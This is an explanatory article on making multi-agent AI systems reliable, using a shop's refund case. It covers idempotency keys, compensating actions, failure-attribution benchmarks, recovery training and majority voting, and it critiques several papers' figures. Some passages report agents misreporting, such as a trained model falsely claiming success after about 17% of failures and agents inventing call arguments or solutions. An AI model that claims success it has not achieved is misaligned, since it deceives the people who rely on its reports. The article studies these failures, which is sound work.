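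### Checking whether the money moved

Some services accept an idempotency key but ignore it. One of the simulated tools in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) publishes to four social platforms but honours keys on only one. On another, a new post can take three minutes to appear in the list of posts, so an agent that checks the list right after a timeout can miss the post and publish it again.

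The shop's code should therefore look up all refunds on charge 7732 with the payment service. If the refund is there, the code saves the receipt and the specialist can tell the customer. If it isn't, the code waits as long as the service's records can lag, then checks again. If the refund is still missing, the code can resend the request, provided the service uses the request's key to avoid processing it twice. Without keys, checking first makes a double refund less likely, but a small risk remains because the original request may still go through after the check.

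The charge should stay marked "refund in progress" until the outcome is known. *KedgeFlow* (2026) treats the permission for an action as used up until the target system provides evidence of what happened. It also distinguishes a request that was never sent from one that had no effect, because the sender's log is enough to confirm that a request was never sent. Its recovery rules are more complete than its software, which cannot yet fully recover from crashes.

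Holding the refund prevents a double payment, but it can leave the customer waiting indefinitely. The shop needs a deadline, perhaps an hour, after which an employee takes over. That employee needs the charge number, the amount, the key, the time of each attempt and the result of each lookup. Until then, saying that the refund is on its way or that it failed would be a guess, so the shop should tell the customer, "We requested your refund but can't yet confirm that it went through."

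### Compensating actions

If a task that changes several systems fails partway, the agents may have to undo the finished steps. A saga is a long operation that developers split into smaller steps, pairing each with a compensating action that reverses it. Suppose Marta wants to exchange her shoes for a more expensive pair. The system reserves the new pair, creates a return label and charges her the difference. If the charge fails, the saga cancels the label and then the reservation. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) uses this reverse order, which makes sense because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

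*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a compensating action is a separate operation. It needs its own permission, can fail, and may not reverse every consequence. The call that cancels the label can time out too, so it needs its own idempotency key.

Some actions can't be fully reversed. Tallam gives the example of a sent email, which the shop can correct but not unsend. If the shop refunds the wrong Marta Weiss, it can ask for the money back, but she may refuse. Other agents may also have acted on the result. If a warehouse agent has already packed the reserved shoes, releasing them in the database won't put them back on the shelf. It is best to leave any irreversible step until last.

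The system also shouldn't compensate for an action until it knows the action happened. If the refund request never reached the payment service and the shop "reverses" it with a new charge of 48 euros, Marta will have paid three times for one order.

Developers can ask the model to work out how to undo its actions, but it may again invent an argument for a call. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) raises this problem with an earlier system that relied on a model to find the inputs for compensating calls, which undo earlier ones. Code can instead take these inputs from the log of the original call, such as the number of a label that the call created.

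### Finding the step that went wrong

A compensating action repairs one customer's case, but the same error could affect other customers unless someone finds the step that caused it. If a refund went to the wrong person, the payments specialist issued it, but the account specialist may have opened the wrong record three steps earlier. The location of the original mistake also determines which checkpoint to restore, because a checkpoint saved after the mistake still contains it.

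Failure attribution means finding the responsible agent and step in the trace of a failed run. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. If *e* is that step and *ê* is the method's guess, step accuracy is

*P(ê = e)*.

Agent accuracy counts a guess as correct if it identifies the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this is easier than identifying the right step because an agent may act many times.

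Early attempts to identify which agent caused a failure, and at which step, had poor results. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method tested found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the step where it went wrong in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

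*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer methods on 184 of these traces. The table shows step accuracy averaged over six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Method | Short traces (average 8.7 steps) | Long traces (average 51.6 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace at once | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| Read one step at a time | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| ECHO, the best earlier method | 32.3% | 16.7% |
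| DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% |

DCFA first has a model list every visible fault, including minor ones that later agents could have corrected. The model then links two steps if the later one depended on the earlier one, and picks a likely decisive error. Finally, it examines neighbouring steps by imagining the run with the steps corrected one after another. If *S_i* measures how closely the imagined result matches the right answer once the first *i* steps are correct, then step *i* contributes

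*ΔS_i = S_i − S_(i−1)*.

In one trace, a browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and another agent invented a solution from them at step 12. DCFA chose step 12 because correcting it brought the largest improvement.

The model only predicts these improvements, and nobody reruns the system to check whether the correction works. DCFA also receives the correct final answer, which a shop may not know until a customer complains. The search through neighbouring steps raised average accuracy only from 30.1% to 32.7% and increased the running time from about 32 to 300 seconds.

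Accuracy has improved further on the short traces. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 55.2% step accuracy with Claude Opus 5, compared with 46.4% when the same model read the raw logs. The predicted step was within three steps of the error in 84% of cases, but this is a loose test on short traces, since a seven-step window covers most of a nine-step trace.

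All these methods look for a single error, but a failed run often contains several. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, use past traces to learn which types of error tend to lead to others. They link type *A* to type *B* if *A* usually comes first and makes *B* more likely, so that

*P(B | A) − P(B | not A)*

is clearly above zero. For some links, they also had a model repair *A* and continue the run, to see whether *B* disappeared. When EDGE finds an error in a new trace, it asks the model to look again for the errors that usually follow.

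This helped name the types of error. On one set of research tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, rose from 33.5% to 42.1%. But the score for getting both the type and the location right rose only from 13.7% to 15.3%, and on software tasks it reached just 2%. F1 also improved on traces that Hou and colleagues had kept out of the learning step, so EDGE wasn't just memorising the test.

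The repair experiments kept every tool result fixed. In the shop, correcting a customer number would change the charges the order system returns, so this method would miss much of how an error spreads between specialists. Hou and colleagues leave testing an automatic repair loop to future work.

Accurately identifying where a run went wrong can lead to useful repairs, at least when people do it. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) analysed 142 failed runs of single agents and marked the first subtask that went wrong in each. They then changed the tools based on what they found, for example by moving rankings and rule checks into ordinary code. Average success rates on separate tasks rose by 6.7 to 12.5% without changing the models.

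With step accuracy around 20% on long traces, an automatic method can suggest where to look but shouldn't decide what to repair. For many errors, the shop can more easily use code to compare the customer number, charge number and amount in every handoff with the original records. The first mismatch shows where the value changed, so no model has to interpret the whole conversation.

### Can training teach an agent to recover?

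*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on more than 50,000 traces, most of which contained a tool failure followed by a recovery. During a run, PALADIN also compares each new failure with a bank of at least 55 examples and applies the recovery from the closest match.

PALADIN's abstract reports that the recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.86%, but its results table gives 89.68%. The 23.75% baseline is Gemma-3-12B with no special training. A version of CRITIC, an existing method, reached 76.34% by picking recoveries from a prepared list. Without its example bank, PALADIN recovered from 61.4% of failures, so looking up the answer accounts for much of its advantage.

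Each test run contains a single labelled failure, such as a timeout or unreadable output. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used in training, simulated the tools in the test and graded the results. The test therefore partly measures how well a model has learned to produce recoveries that GPT-5 rates highly. The paper also reports results for unseen kinds of error, but the recovery rates for all four models match those in the main results, so it is unclear how much these extra results add. In Qi and colleagues' tests, PALADIN raised the average rate of tool errors once names and descriptions changed.

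The four measures also leave out harm that matters to the shop, such as duplicate payments. PALADIN's guide to common failures recommends retrying after a timeout, on the grounds that timeouts are usually temporary. That works for reading an order, but retrying a refund without an idempotency key can pay the customer twice. Even after training, Gemma falsely claimed success after about 17% of failures.

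Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, has a similar gap. This benchmark injects faults into 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online retail. It measures

*R(k, ε, λ)*,

the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task when the wording has changed by *ε* and tools fail at intensity *λ*. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both old by now.

With faults in 15 to 20% of tool calls, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs when the only faults were timeouts and in 75 of 80 when they were rate limits, which reject calls that come too often. Some agents gave up at a rate limit instead of waiting, which is another reason to put backoff in code. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and one that wrote reflections on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. Either difference could be chance. Rewording the tasks did more damage, lowering Gemini's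 success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%.

The timeouts were easy to handle because the simulated tool never ran when one occurred. Repeating the call was always safe, so the test can't show whether an agent would pay twice. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in RetryBench by replaying each decision in every situation consistent with what the agent saw, including the one where the first call had succeeded. A shop should test its refund tool the same way, by letting the test service pay the refund and then withholding the confirmation from the agent.

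### Do more votes make an answer safe?

A system can also run the same step several times and take the majority answer. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, claim that this can reduce errors to 3.4 per million, a standard from manufacturing. If each of *n* agents is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least half are wrong is

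*P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k)*, summed from *k = ⌈n/2⌉* to *n*,

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose which *k* agents are wrong. With a 5% error rate, five votes reduce the error to about 0.12% and thirteen to about one in a million.

The result depends on independence, and the paper's own measurements show that errors aren't independent. It reports a correlation *ρ* between agents' errors of 0.42 for copies of one model, 0.18 when the copies answer with more randomness, and 0.08 for models from different families. For correlated errors, it gives the bound

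*(1 − ρ) · P(n, p) + ρ · p*.

The second term doesn't shrink as the number of votes grows. Putting the reported correlations into the formula, with *p* = 5%, gives these error rates:

| Agents | Correlation | Five votes | Thirteen votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.12% | 0.0001% |
| Different model families | 0.08 | 0.51% | 0.40% |
| One model, more randomness | 0.18 | 1.0% | 0.90% |
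| One model | 0.42 | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Even with different model families, thirteen votes give a bound of about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the claimed 3.4. The paper states that the target can be met with a correlation of up to about 0.99, but its formula solves for 1 − *ρ* instead of *ρ*. With thirteen votes, the correct limit on the correlation is about 0.00005. The real error rate could be below the bound, depending on how the errors cluster, but the formula can't support the paper's claim.

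Voting still reduces random mistakes, and cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.5% would be worthwhile for a decision such as whether a message is about a return or a double charge. But voting can't correct errors that all the voters share, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. For example, thirteen order specialists that read the same outdated list of charges will all miss the duplicate charge.

The agents should also vote on the refund before anyone issues it, and code should then make a single call with one key. If five specialists each call `issue_refund` to compare the results, the customer may receive 240 euros. When the agents disagree, Patel and colleagues' system asks more agents. It did this for 8 to 14% of actions, depending on the type of work. When the vote on a refund is split, looking up the charge again or asking an employee is better than asking more agents.
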